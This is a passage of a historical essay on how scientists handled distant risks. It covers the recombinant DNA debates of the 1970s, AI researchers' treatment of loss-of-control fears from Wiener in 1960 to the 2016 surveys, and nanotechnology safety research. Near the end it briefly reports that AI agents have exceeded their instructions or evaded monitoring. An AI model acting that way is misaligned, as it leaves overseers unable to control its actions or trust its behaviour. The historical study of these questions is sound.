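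Historians may have made too much of the Cambridge dispute. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, notes that an oral history project at MIT recorded the dispute as it happened and later gave scholars much of their evidence. He argues that the project helped turn Cambridge into the dramatic climax of the national debate, although the events were less revolutionary.

### The campaign against legislation

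Congress took up recombinant DNA in early 1977. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the controversy in the magazine *Distillations*, describes a proposal by Representative Richard Ottinger to punish violations of the guidelines with prison and fines of up to $50,000. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills, and none became law.

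Paul Berg, who had organised the 1974 letter, spent much of this time speaking against such proposals to city councils, university boards and Congress. He told legislators that controls on the content and methods of research would "discourage and disillusion young scientists". Harlyn Halvorson, president of the American Society for Microbiology, coordinated much of the lobbying in Washington. University patent offices also took an interest. In August 1977 a patent administrator at the University of Minnesota asked a government patent lawyer for help deciding which bill deserved "our efforts" (Fornell, 1977, *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*). Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his own bill.

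The threat of legislation probably kept the rules strict for longer. Walters suggests that NIH was slow to revise them partly because Congress seemed ready to create a new regulator if it disliked what NIH did. NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978, when the bills were failing.

### Regrets and dissent

James Watson was the first of the 1974 letter's signers to turn publicly against it. He had earlier been fairly cautious. When Francis Black suggested at the 1973 meeting on tumour viruses that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for progress against cancer, Watson objected that the dead could include people with no part in the work. But at Asilomar in 1975 he called for an end to the pause, and Maxine Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months. By 1977 he was calling the pause "a silly emotional response" and comparing it to the rush to build fallout shelters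 in the early 1960s.

Berg took longer to change his mind, and he gave scientific reasons. In March 1977 he told a television interviewer that the letter had been right "in that time and place" but would not say whether he would write it again. In February 1978 he drafted a replacement, which he never published because by then he didn't need to. In it he wrote that more than 250 studies had produced "no indication of harm to humans or the environment", called the earlier fears exaggerated, and opposed legislation.

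Other eminent biologists thought the guidelines too weak. Robert Sinsheimer, who headed biology at the California Institute of Technology and had been at Asilomar, feared that moving genes between bacteria and higher organisms, which evolution had kept largely separate, could have consequences nobody could foresee. He wanted the work confined to a few secure sites. Erwin Chargaff, whose findings on the chemistry of DNA had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out its structure, objected in *Science* in 1976 to any use of *E. coli*, because it lives in people. He added that nobody could recall a new form of life once it had escaped. A critic's statement in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) extended the objection to any organism that exchanges genes with *E. coli*.

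Researchers could test some of these objections by measuring how long K-12 survives in a gut and how often it passes on the plasmids that carry the new genes. Sinsheimer's concern about evolution was much harder to test, and a few years of safe laboratory work could not answer it.

### The Falmouth conference

In June 1977 about fifty scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of K-12. They included specialists in intestinal disease and epidemics. Few such specialists had been at Asilomar. Sherwood Gorbach, an expert on gut infections, chaired the meeting and reported its conclusions to NIH on 14 July.

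The participants considered whether an inserted gene could turn K-12 into a germ that spreads from person to person. Such a germ has to survive the stomach, establish itself among the gut bacteria, cause damage and reach new hosts. K-12 had lived in laboratories for about fifty years and was poor at the first steps. When volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared within days. Researchers had also added genes to K-12 from *Shigella*, the cause of bacterial dysentery, but had failed to produce a fully disease-causing strain.

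The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* had made a similar argument for general readers that February. Early in the century, the biologist Élie Metchnikoff had hoped to prolong life by eating yogurt, whose bacteria were meant to displace harmful ones in the gut. The experiments failed, which suggests that it is hard for new bacteria to establish themselves there.

An accidental epidemic is much less likely because a bacterium would need several properties at once to cause one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that K-12 lacks three of these properties, and that a random piece of DNA has one chance in 1,000 of supplying each. If the chances are independent, a random piece would supply all three once in a billion attempts. The calculation doesn't apply if a researcher chooses genes because they cause disease, or if the DNA moves into a wild strain that already has the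 other properties.

The Falmouth participants agreed that K-12 would not become an epidemic pathogen. They were less certain whether it might pass its new DNA to wild bacteria or harm anyone who swallowed it.

### Testing polyoma virus in mice

Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe at NIH tested the fear that bacteria could deliver a working virus to an animal. Their team chose polyoma virus, which made the test sensitive because it infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in some rodents. They inserted the whole viral genome into plasmids, put the plasmids into weakened K-12, and gave the live bacteria to mice by feeding or injection. They then checked the mice for antibodies, which would reveal an infection. They did the work under maximum containment at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

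Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid did not infect the mice. Purified DNA could infect them after injection if the researchers had first cut the viral part free of the plasmid. Joining two copies end to end also made infection possible, because the mouse's cells could then recover a complete viral genome. The cloned DNA was still far less infectious than the virus itself.

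Most biologists found this reassuring, because laboratories already handled the virus under much lighter precautions. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon disagreed in *Nature* in December 1979, arguing that the infections that did occur showed that cloning could give a virus a new route into animals. Both readings are consistent with the results, because most biologists were comparing the risk from cloned DNA with the risk from handling the virus, while Rosenberg and Simon were comparing it with the risk from ordinary gut bacteria, which carry no polyoma.

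NIH relaxed the guidelines in steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | First guidelines; many experiments need P3 or P4 laboratories |
| December 1978 | Much lighter requirements for most work with K-12 |
| September 1979 | Advisory committee votes to exempt most K-12 experiments |
| January 1980 | Nearly all experiments move to the lowest level |
| 1980–82 | Further relaxation; local institutions take over most remaining oversight |

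Some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to go further by abolishing the advisory committee and making the guidelines voluntary. Distillations states that the guidelines became voluntary in 1981, but Walters recounts that Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman resisted the proposal and kept the committee and a reduced set of rules.

### Did politics produce the consensus?

The historian Susan Wright argues that the scientific agreement owed more to power than to evidence. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright (2016) writes that governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public settled the matter by pressing their interests, "not through the resolution of technical problems". *Molecular Politics* follows the argument through meetings at Bethesda, Falmouth and Ascot and the defeat of the bills in Congress.

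The way people used the Falmouth meeting supports her argument. The participants had agreed on a narrow point about epidemics and one strain of bacteria, K-12, but ten days after Gorbach's letter the *New York Times* ran a piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". In his 1978 draft, Berg likewise concluded from the safety of K-12 that the country needed no law of any kind on recombinant DNA.

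Some later results were also less reassuring than the speed of the relaxation implied. In December 1979 Richard Goldstein, a Harvard microbiologist on the advisory committee, urged Fredrickson to reconsider the K-12 exemption. Disabled strains had survived in people at higher levels than predicted, and K-12 had lasted longer than expected in sewage plants and on laboratory benches. Tests of gene transfer had left out anaerobes, which make up most of the bacteria in the gut. Goldstein also described an organised letter-writing campaign for exemptions. That month the committee had voted on a plan to clone parts of the foot-and-mouth virus and send them to the biotechnology company Genentech. A lay member told the others only after the vote about an outbreak the year before near the laboratory that supplied the virus.

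Britain's advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy. After 1978, fear of foreign competition grew, the unions' reservations had less influence, and the two countries' policies converged. The convergence fits Wright's thesis, but it would also have happened if both countries were responding to the same reassuring evidence.

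The strongest evidence against her is that cautious people changed their minds after working on the problem. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had answered the 1974 letter with a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions, and had stopped some of his own experiments. While building the first approved EK2 strain, he learned how poorly K-12 survives outside the laboratory, and in 1977 he told Fredrickson that he no longer thought most of this work dangerous. Experts on intestinal disease, who had less to gain from gene cloning than molecular biologists did, agreed with him.

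Wright's thesis therefore explains the speed and breadth of the relaxation better than it explains the scientific judgement about K-12. By 1979 biologists had good grounds for thinking they had overestimated the risk of an epidemic from that strain. Their grounds for setting aside the questions about gene transfer were weaker, but the prospect of commercial products and foreign competition gave them reasons not to wait for answers.

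### What fifty years of use can show

No accident of the kind people debated at Asilomar is known to have happened. Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that none of the hypothetical hazards had appeared, and the technique has since become routine. Strict containment can't explain the absence of accidents, because most of the work since 1980 has been done at the lowest containment level.

A record without accidents puts an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. If *n* independent experiments cause no harm, then with 95% confidence the chance of harm in each is below about 3/*n*. For the 250 studies in Berg's draft, the limit was 1.2%, which was not very reassuring. If the true risk had been one in 1,000, there would still have been a 78% chance of seeing no accident. A million harmless experiments would lower the limit to three in a million. This assumes that somebody would notice the harm,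 and an illness that took decades to develop might be missed.

The record provides little evidence about experiments that the rules kept rare, such as putting genes for powerful toxins into bacteria. It also leaves open the questions of weapons and human genetic engineering, which the organisers kept off the 1975 agenda. Someone building a weapon would choose a microbe that spreads well, unlike K-12, and add genes that make it more harmful. Park and Thacher (1977) observed in *Dealing With Experts* that ideas for genetic engineering that had once seemed far-fetched were already starting to seem less so.

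Caution cost fairly little by comparison. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the advisory committee delayed the research by two or three years at most.

### Why Boston's biotechnology firms wanted local rules

Biotechnology companies had no NIH grants to lose, so the guidelines did not bind them. They could move to a town without rules, and several in California did. Scheffler found that firms around Boston tried this and then changed their approach.

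Biogen, founded by an international group of scientists, began looking for an American site in 1980. An investor warned it about Cambridge's biohazards committee, but its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and officials in nearby Malden had also raised concerns. One executive concluded that Cambridge was preferable because there "the battle […] has been fought". The company helped to revive the city's ordinance, which the council had accidentally repealed in 1978. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused a full annual public review of its permit because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city might then close.

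The Genetics Institute also found that it was harder to open a laboratory in towns without rules. When it proposed one in Somerville in early 1981, some 200 residents came to discuss it. One alderman asked how they were supposed to feel if the work had frightened scientists five years earlier. The company dropped the site and tried Boston, where hundreds more people turned out and the city wrote its own ordinance. In 1982 the company moved to Cambridge, which already had one.

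University scientists and new companies had reason to see the Cambridge ordinance differently. The scientists already had laboratories and federal money, so for them it mostly meant delay. A new company had to borrow for a specialised building that could cost four times as much as ordinary offices. Banks were reluctant to lend against discoveries the company had not yet made, and protesters could ruin it by stopping construction. Lenders and landlords began asking the Cambridge committee for proof that a firm had its permit. From the early 1990s the industry's association offered towns a model ordinance much like Cambridge's, and by 2024 ninety communities in the area had rules on recombinant DNA.

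The firms were not asking for strict regulation, and they helped write the rules they praised. They also arrived after NIH had decided that most of the work was safe. But their behaviour counts against the idea that a field must play down public fears to protect its funding. Boston's companies found that residents' fears caused them the most trouble in towns that had never debated recombinant DNA work, and that they could show banks a permit from a sceptical city.

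## How AI researchers treated loss of control as science fiction, 1960 to 2016

From 1960 to 2016, many AI researchers regarded loss of control as a subject for novels and films. Biologists could test some of their fears by feeding bacteria to volunteers and viral DNA to mice, but AI researchers could not test this one because nobody had built a machine capable of escaping human control. They argued about the danger mainly by analogy.

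### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he drafted an article for the *New York Times* in 1949 predicting that machines would do what people asked, not what people ought to have asked. He gave up on the article after the editor asked for another version.

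*Science* published a fuller argument on 6 May 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by rejecting the common reassurance that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He cited checkers programs that used the record of past games to adjust how much weight they gave each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it.

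Wiener thought such machines would be dangerous if they acted quickly and pursued the wrong purpose. People might not understand what a fast machine was doing until it was too late to switch it off. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might likewise win on points at the cost of national survival. People who could not interfere with a machine therefore had to give it exactly the purpose they wanted, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

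Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, gives more of Samuel's reasoning. He thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine itself will have. He expected programs to rewrite their own rules, and even to design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He guessed that building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary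 on the same night.

This is a good argument against the idea that a machine could rebel, but it does not address the bottle factory example, in which the machine has no will and does exactly what its owner told it to do. The harm comes from what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, since an owner who asks for as many bottles as possible is also asking for a full warehouse without realizing it.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for social scientists, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He worked for a company that sold computers, so he had an interest in reassuring people, but he also knew from experience how much instruction a machine needed before it could beat him at checkers.

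Two decades after responding to Wiener's argument, Samuel (1981) turned to Wiener's state of mind, describing "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. He noted that Wiener had been calm in 1952, partly because Wiener thought computers would always be far simpler than brains. Engineers had since undermined that reason for calm by making computers much faster and more complex, but Samuel still concluded that the later fears were largely unjustified because computers had done so much good.

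### Good's hypothesis

In his 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good challenged Samuel's assumption that the designer must stay ahead of the machine. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Such a machine would design its successors whether or not people understood how.

Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built early, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on it. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. But he offered no method for making the machine docile, and he wrongly thought somebody would probably build it before 2000.

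Other leading researchers were making similar promises. Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Researchers who made such forecasts could not consistently dismiss loss of control by saying that such machines were impossible. Samuel was more consistent because he doubted that anyone could build an independent machine.

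Burck himself objected that such warnings were speculative. When David Johnson and Arthur Kobler wrote in *Science* that military computers might react too fast for human judgement, he complained that they had argued "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation". He still thought that only fools would ignore such warnings.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Wiener also worried that people would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote a book about this concern.

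In 1966 Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's remarks into questions. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recounts that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as those of a judge or a psychiatrist, even if computers can do them.

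John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. He described it as "moralistic and incoherent" and as "new left sloganeering" (quoted in The Guardian, 2023). According to Weizenbaum's reply, *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), the review also asked what objection there could be to a computer therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that a patient treated by a machine would learn to see himself as an object.

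In his review, McCarthy also warned outsiders that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind the book, a claim Weizenbaum called "bizarre and absurd". McCarthy also read the book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. But Weizenbaum had written that he saw no way to set an upper limit on how intelligent a computer could become, only that its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns.

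Two other Stanford scientists were more measured. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought every scientist should consider the book's questions, but preferred Wiener's calmer way of raising them. He objected mainly that Weizenbaum saw no need to give reasons for stopping dangerous research. Weizenbaum had just attacked recombinant DNA research on similar grounds in a letter to *Science*. Buchanan replied that the public could not make informed decisions if scientists gave no reasons for theirs. As a partial remedy, he also proposed programs that could explain their reasoning and assumptions to the people relying on them.

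The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had attended the Asilomar meeting in 1975, worried that Joseph Weizenbaum's criticism might disparage researchers with modest and achievable goals. He called this the "mischief of such criticism" in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, and described much of the book's case as a repeated assertion of personal faith.

AI researchers did not silence Weizenbaum. In a message that September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that Lederberg seemed to have revised his review partly in response to Weizenbaum's comments, that Buchanan's review did not offend him, and that McCarthy seemed unwilling to change anything. Stanford was planning to publish all three reviews together with Weizenbaum's answer to McCarthy. Weizenbaum stayed at MIT until he retired in 1988, but he became increasingly isolated.

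### The Lighthill report and the cost of grand claims

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field. Lighthill found that no part of it had "produced the major impact that was then promised". He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities a program must consider multiply at every step. A game of checkers has about 10^40 possible choices of move, according to Burck. A computer that examined a billion of them every second would need more than 10^23 years to finish. Samuel's checkers program used rules of thumb to avoid most of this work, but Lighthill doubted that such methods would succeed beyond narrow problems.

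The council cut its support for AI. The US Defense Department's research agency also became less willing to fund open-ended work in the 1970s. AI slumped again in the late 1980s, when companies found that expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, were expensive to maintain.

There is good evidence that these disappointments made researchers wary of large claims. Lederberg wrote in his review that the prophecies of the 1950s were "simply wrong", and that the wiser scientists should have learned not to make such forecasts. In 2005 John Markoff of the *New York Times* reported that at the field's low point some researchers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of seeming like wild-eyed dreamers.

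Embarrassment over the field's earlier promises may have discouraged researchers from discussing risk, though this is an inference. Anyone who warned that machines might escape control was also predicting that they would become very capable, so the warning could sound like another such promise. The Guardian suggests that researchers answered Weizenbaum so angrily partly because he seemed to be attacking them when they were already struggling. That is plausible, but the newspaper cites nobody who said so.

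The funding cuts cannot fully explain why researchers dismissed loss of control, because Samuel published his refutation thirteen years before the Lighthill report. Moreover, Lighthill complained that AI did too little, so researchers had no reason to think that funders were about to abandon them because AI was too dangerous.

### Machine ethics and the Singularity Institute

Academics found it easier to study how machines behave when they left out superhuman intelligence. In November 2005 the main American AI society, now called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held a symposium on machine ethics, research on enabling machines to make ethically acceptable decisions.

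Two of the organisers, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, had built MedEthEx, a program for deciding whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scored each choice by how far it met or violated the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. It then learned a general rule from cases on which ethicists agreed. The worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or seriously fail to benefit the patient.

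In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen compared programs that start from an ethical theory with programs that learn from experience, and recommended combining the two. They expected a computer acting without human oversight to cause a catastrophe within a few years, but they meant systems such as those that trade shares or run power grids.

Machine ethics remained a small subject, but researchers treated it as legitimate. The journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on it in 2006, and its critics offered arguments against it. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, objected that a program which calculates the answer to a dilemma does not face an ethical decision as a person does, because it feels no temptation to do wrong.

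Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no degree, worked on a different problem, outside the universities. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which relied on donations. He wanted to know how to build a machine whose goals would be good for people and would stay that way while it rewrote its own program. He thought a list of rules would fail, because a much cleverer machine would find ways to satisfy the rules that the people who wrote them had not imagined. Wiener had described the same problem in his bottle factory example, but the machine Yudkowsky had in mind could also improve itself.

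Academics had a scientific reason to prefer machine ethics. The Andersons could check their program against ethicists' judgements of new cases, but Yudkowsky had no self-improving machine to test his proposals on. His institute also published much of its work on its own website instead of in journals, and its name linked it to popular prophecies about a "singularity". Academics still paid him some attention. Oxford University Press published a chapter by Yudkowsky in 2008, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited it in the next edition of the field's standard textbook, which appeared at the end of 2009.

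### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of AAAI, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. Under the terms of reference published by AAAI, the panel was to respond to concerns about loss of human control. The terms cited Good as the source of the idea of an intelligence explosion and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge as a source of the idea of a singularity.

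The panel had 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Almost all were computer scientists, and none came from the Singularity Institute. After months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of them met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

The panel worked in three subgroups. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, summarised their findings that August.

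| Subgroup in the chairs' report | Subjects | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns, control | Intelligence explosion, singularity, loss of control | Tell the public that radical outcomes are unlikely; study how to verify the behaviour of complex systems |
| Shorter-term challenges | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, criminal use | Make AI explain its reasoning; begin work on defences against misuse |
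| Ethical and legal issues | Liability, medical and military decisions, machines that imitate emotion | Involve ethicists, psychologists and lawyers |

On AAAI's own page, the second subgroup has a different name, "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". The change from that name may reflect only what the subgroup's members chose to discuss, but it removed a question about when large advances might come.

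Panel members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But the chairs did not give those reasons in their report. They came closest when they remarked that AI scientists found progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

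Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its possible forms, because technical work would show how likely and how dangerous each was. This was sensible advice, but it conflicted with the plan to assure the public that the likelihood was low. If researchers still needed to define the event before they could estimate its likelihood, they were not ready to give that assurance.

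The panel also applied a looser standard to criminal misuse. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case of advanced AI being used maliciously, but they recommended research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Misuse was easier to imagine in detail because malicious software already existed, which partly justifies the difference. Even so, the recommendation shows that the panel did not reject a danger merely because nobody had yet seen it.

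In their report the chairs attributed fears about loss of control to lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers. They discussed the intelligence explosion without mentioning Good, the mathematician who proposed it, and compared research on controlling machines to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. This is boundary work in Gieryn's terms, because it placed Good's hypothesis, and a worry that Wiener had published in *Science*, outside the field. But the panel did discuss loss of control, whereas the organisers of the 1975 meeting did not allow discussion of biological weapons.

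Horvitz and Selman had chosen Asilomar partly for its history, but they wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden advance, whereas AI had progressed gradually and the sense of urgency came from non-experts. This distinction was fair at the time, because no AI laboratory was about to build the kind of machine people feared.

The press gave a different impression of the panel's work. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a *New York Times* article of 25 July 2009 headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

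### Mars, 2030 and a survey of fellows

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk brought the argument to a much larger public. Machine-learning researchers were starting to accept some work on safety at the time. Several members of the 2009 panel defended the sceptical view.

Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in March 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He explained that people might one day overcrowd Mars, but nobody can do anything productive about it before anyone lives there.

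Whether Ng's conclusion is right depends on how long the preparations take. If a danger is 40 years away and preventing it takes 30 years of research, the research must start within ten years. His conclusion holds if the research is quick, or if it cannot start until the technology exists. Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to send people to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

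Horvitz had meanwhile set up the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford as a successor to the AAAI panel. Its first report, published in September 2016, had 17 authors, five of whom had served on the earlier panel. The group found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They wrote that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own, and that nobody was likely to do so in the near future. Their task was to describe life in a typical North American city in 2030, so it was reasonable to consider only imminent threats, but this left open Bostrom's question about what came later.

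Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, went further that month in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had sent 193 AAAI fellows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty of them (41%) replied.

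| Answer | Fellows | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni combined the two groups that gave the most distant answers, 74 fellows in all, and reported that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". But 75% of respondents expected somebody to build it eventually, and the 74 fellows were only 38% of those he had written to.

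Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine in November. They objected mainly that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, so the survey could not support his headline. A person can expect superintelligence in 50 years and still be very worried about it. They cited an earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, that did ask about consequences. More than half of its respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly for humanity. That survey also had a low response rate, and some of the people it approached had attended conferences on advanced AI, so it is weak evidence of what the whole field thought.

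### The arguments in December 2026

Samuel and Ng gave reasons that other people could examine, while the 2009 panel mostly reported its opinion and Etzioni surveyed opinions. But Samuel was wrong to think that people had to understand how to do a task before a machine could do it. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which learn from data, and their developers can explain only part of how they reach an answer. These networks are closer to the brain-like machines that Samuel treated as a remote exception than to the programs he wrote. Lederberg made a better forecast in 1976, when he expected people to solve problems with programs they did not understand. He wrote that such a program would be an experiment, "to be validated only by experience".

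The panel's remark about disappointing progress no longer applies. AI systems now help build their successors, a limited form of the process Good described, although people still direct it. The panel's advice to study verification and define the intelligence explosion has lasted much better than its plan to reassure the public.

The fellows who answered Etzioni's survey were right about the first ten years, since no system yet surpasses the best people in practically every field. But machines can escape control in smaller ways long before they reach that level. AI companies have reported agents that exceeded their instructions or evaded monitoring, sometimes while pursuing an ordinary task too literally, much as Wiener had described. Nobody has lost control of AI on the scale that he and Good feared.

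Some of the people involved have changed their public position. Geoffrey Hinton, who answered Etzioni's survey, began warning of extinction in 2023. He and Horvitz signed that year's statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. AI had improved sharply by then, which suggests that technical judgement was a large part of the earlier calm. The change is weaker evidence about the role of reputation, because by 2023 a warning no longer clearly hurt the field. The Guardian reports that some critics think talk of a distant catastrophe helps AI companies by distracting from the harm their products already do.

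## How risk work passed to toxicologists and ethicists

A field warned about a distant danger may set up a research programme on a nearer one and treat that programme as its answer to the warning.

This substitution favours questions that existing methods can settle, such as whether a powder damages the lungs. The answers may lead to restrictions on a product or procedure, but they are unlikely to discredit the field. Once agencies fund this work and reviewers ask about it, researchers come to mean it when they speak of "responsible" science. Anyone still worried about the original danger then seems to be neglecting the real risks. This can happen without bad faith, since scientists normally start with problems they know how to study.

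### From machines to particles

In June 2003, when British newspapers were discussing "grey goo", the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) describes a workshop held for the study, where many participants thought that self-replicating "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible. Some experts wanted more research on nanotubes and other particles, which might be hazardous in unpredictable ways.

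The two academies' final report, in July 2004, kept to this division, and most of its safety recommendations concerned loose manufactured particles. The academies recommended that factories and laboratories treat these as hazardous, and that everyone avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible until more was known. They also recommended that regulators treat a familiar chemical as a new substance when a company sold it in the form of nanoparticles.

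The last recommendation is based on the fact that dividing a material more finely increases its surface area. A cube one centimetre wide has a surface of six square centimetres. Cut into cubes ten nanometres wide, the same material has a surface of 600 square metres, more than two tennis courts. Chemical reactions with the body take place at the surface, so a safety test on the coarse material may be a poor guide to the safety of the fine one.

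The academies are unlikely to have focused on nanoparticles to protect the industry, because companies were already selling sunscreens that contained them. "Grey goo" threatened nanotechnology's image but no existing product. Studying nanoparticles instead was therefore safer for the field as a whole but riskier for some of its firms.

In the United States, the 2003 Act required a centre that would study nanotechnology's effects on society and identify problems in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies considered this requirement met when the National Science Foundation (NSF), acting alone, funded two university centres, at Santa Barbara and Arizona State.

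The centres did some work on the future. Researchers at Arizona State promoted "anticipatory governance", which means preparing institutions for several possible futures without predicting which will come. In 2008 they helped to organise a forum in which 74 members of the public, at six sites, discussed the use of nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. But the researchers were mostly social scientists, so they were much better equipped to study what people thought of assemblers than to work out whether anyone could build one.

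### What the toxicologists found

The hazards of particles turned out to be real. In 2008 a team led from the University of Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. The lining there resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos can cause cancer. Like long asbestos fibres, long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and small scars, but short or tangled nanotubes did not. This is probably because the immune cells that clear away debris cannot swallow fibres much longer than themselves.

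Injection bypasses the lungs, so the experiment did not show that workers would inhale enough nanotubes to become ill. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) nevertheless recommended a limit of one microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre of workplace air. The following year the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but found too little evidence to classify the others.

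The US government had defined nanotechnology mainly by size, which was a poor guide to which materials were harmful. Size did matter for some materials. NIOSH's recommended limit for very fine titanium dioxide dust, set in 2011, is eight times stricter than its limit for the coarser kind. But the danger also depends on a material's shape, length, coating and route into the body. Titanium dioxide in sunscreen, for example, seems much less worrying than the dust, because most studies have found that hardly any gets through healthy skin.

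### How much the government spent on safety

US agencies began reporting research on environment, health and safety as a separate category in 2007. Over the next nine years they spent about $795 million on it, excluding a small amount of economic stimulus money. The figures to 2015 come from the Congressional Research Service and the later ones from the National Science and Technology Council.

| Fiscal year | Category | Safety research ($ million) | Whole initiative ($ million) | Share |
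|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Environment, health and safety | 48.3 | 1,424.1 | 3.4% |
| 2010 | Environment, health and safety | 90.2 | 1,912.8 | 4.7% |
| 2012 | Environment, health and safety | 109.9 | 1,857.3 | 5.9% |
| 2013 | Environment, health and safety | 115.1 | 1,550.2 | 7.4% |
| 2015 (estimate) | Environment, health and safety | 98.9 | 1,487.8 | 6.6% |
| 2024 | Responsible development | 53.9 | 2,248.3 | 2.4% |
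| 2025 (estimate) | Responsible development | 49.1 | 2,122.4 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | Responsible development | 15.5 | 1,449.1 | 1.1% |

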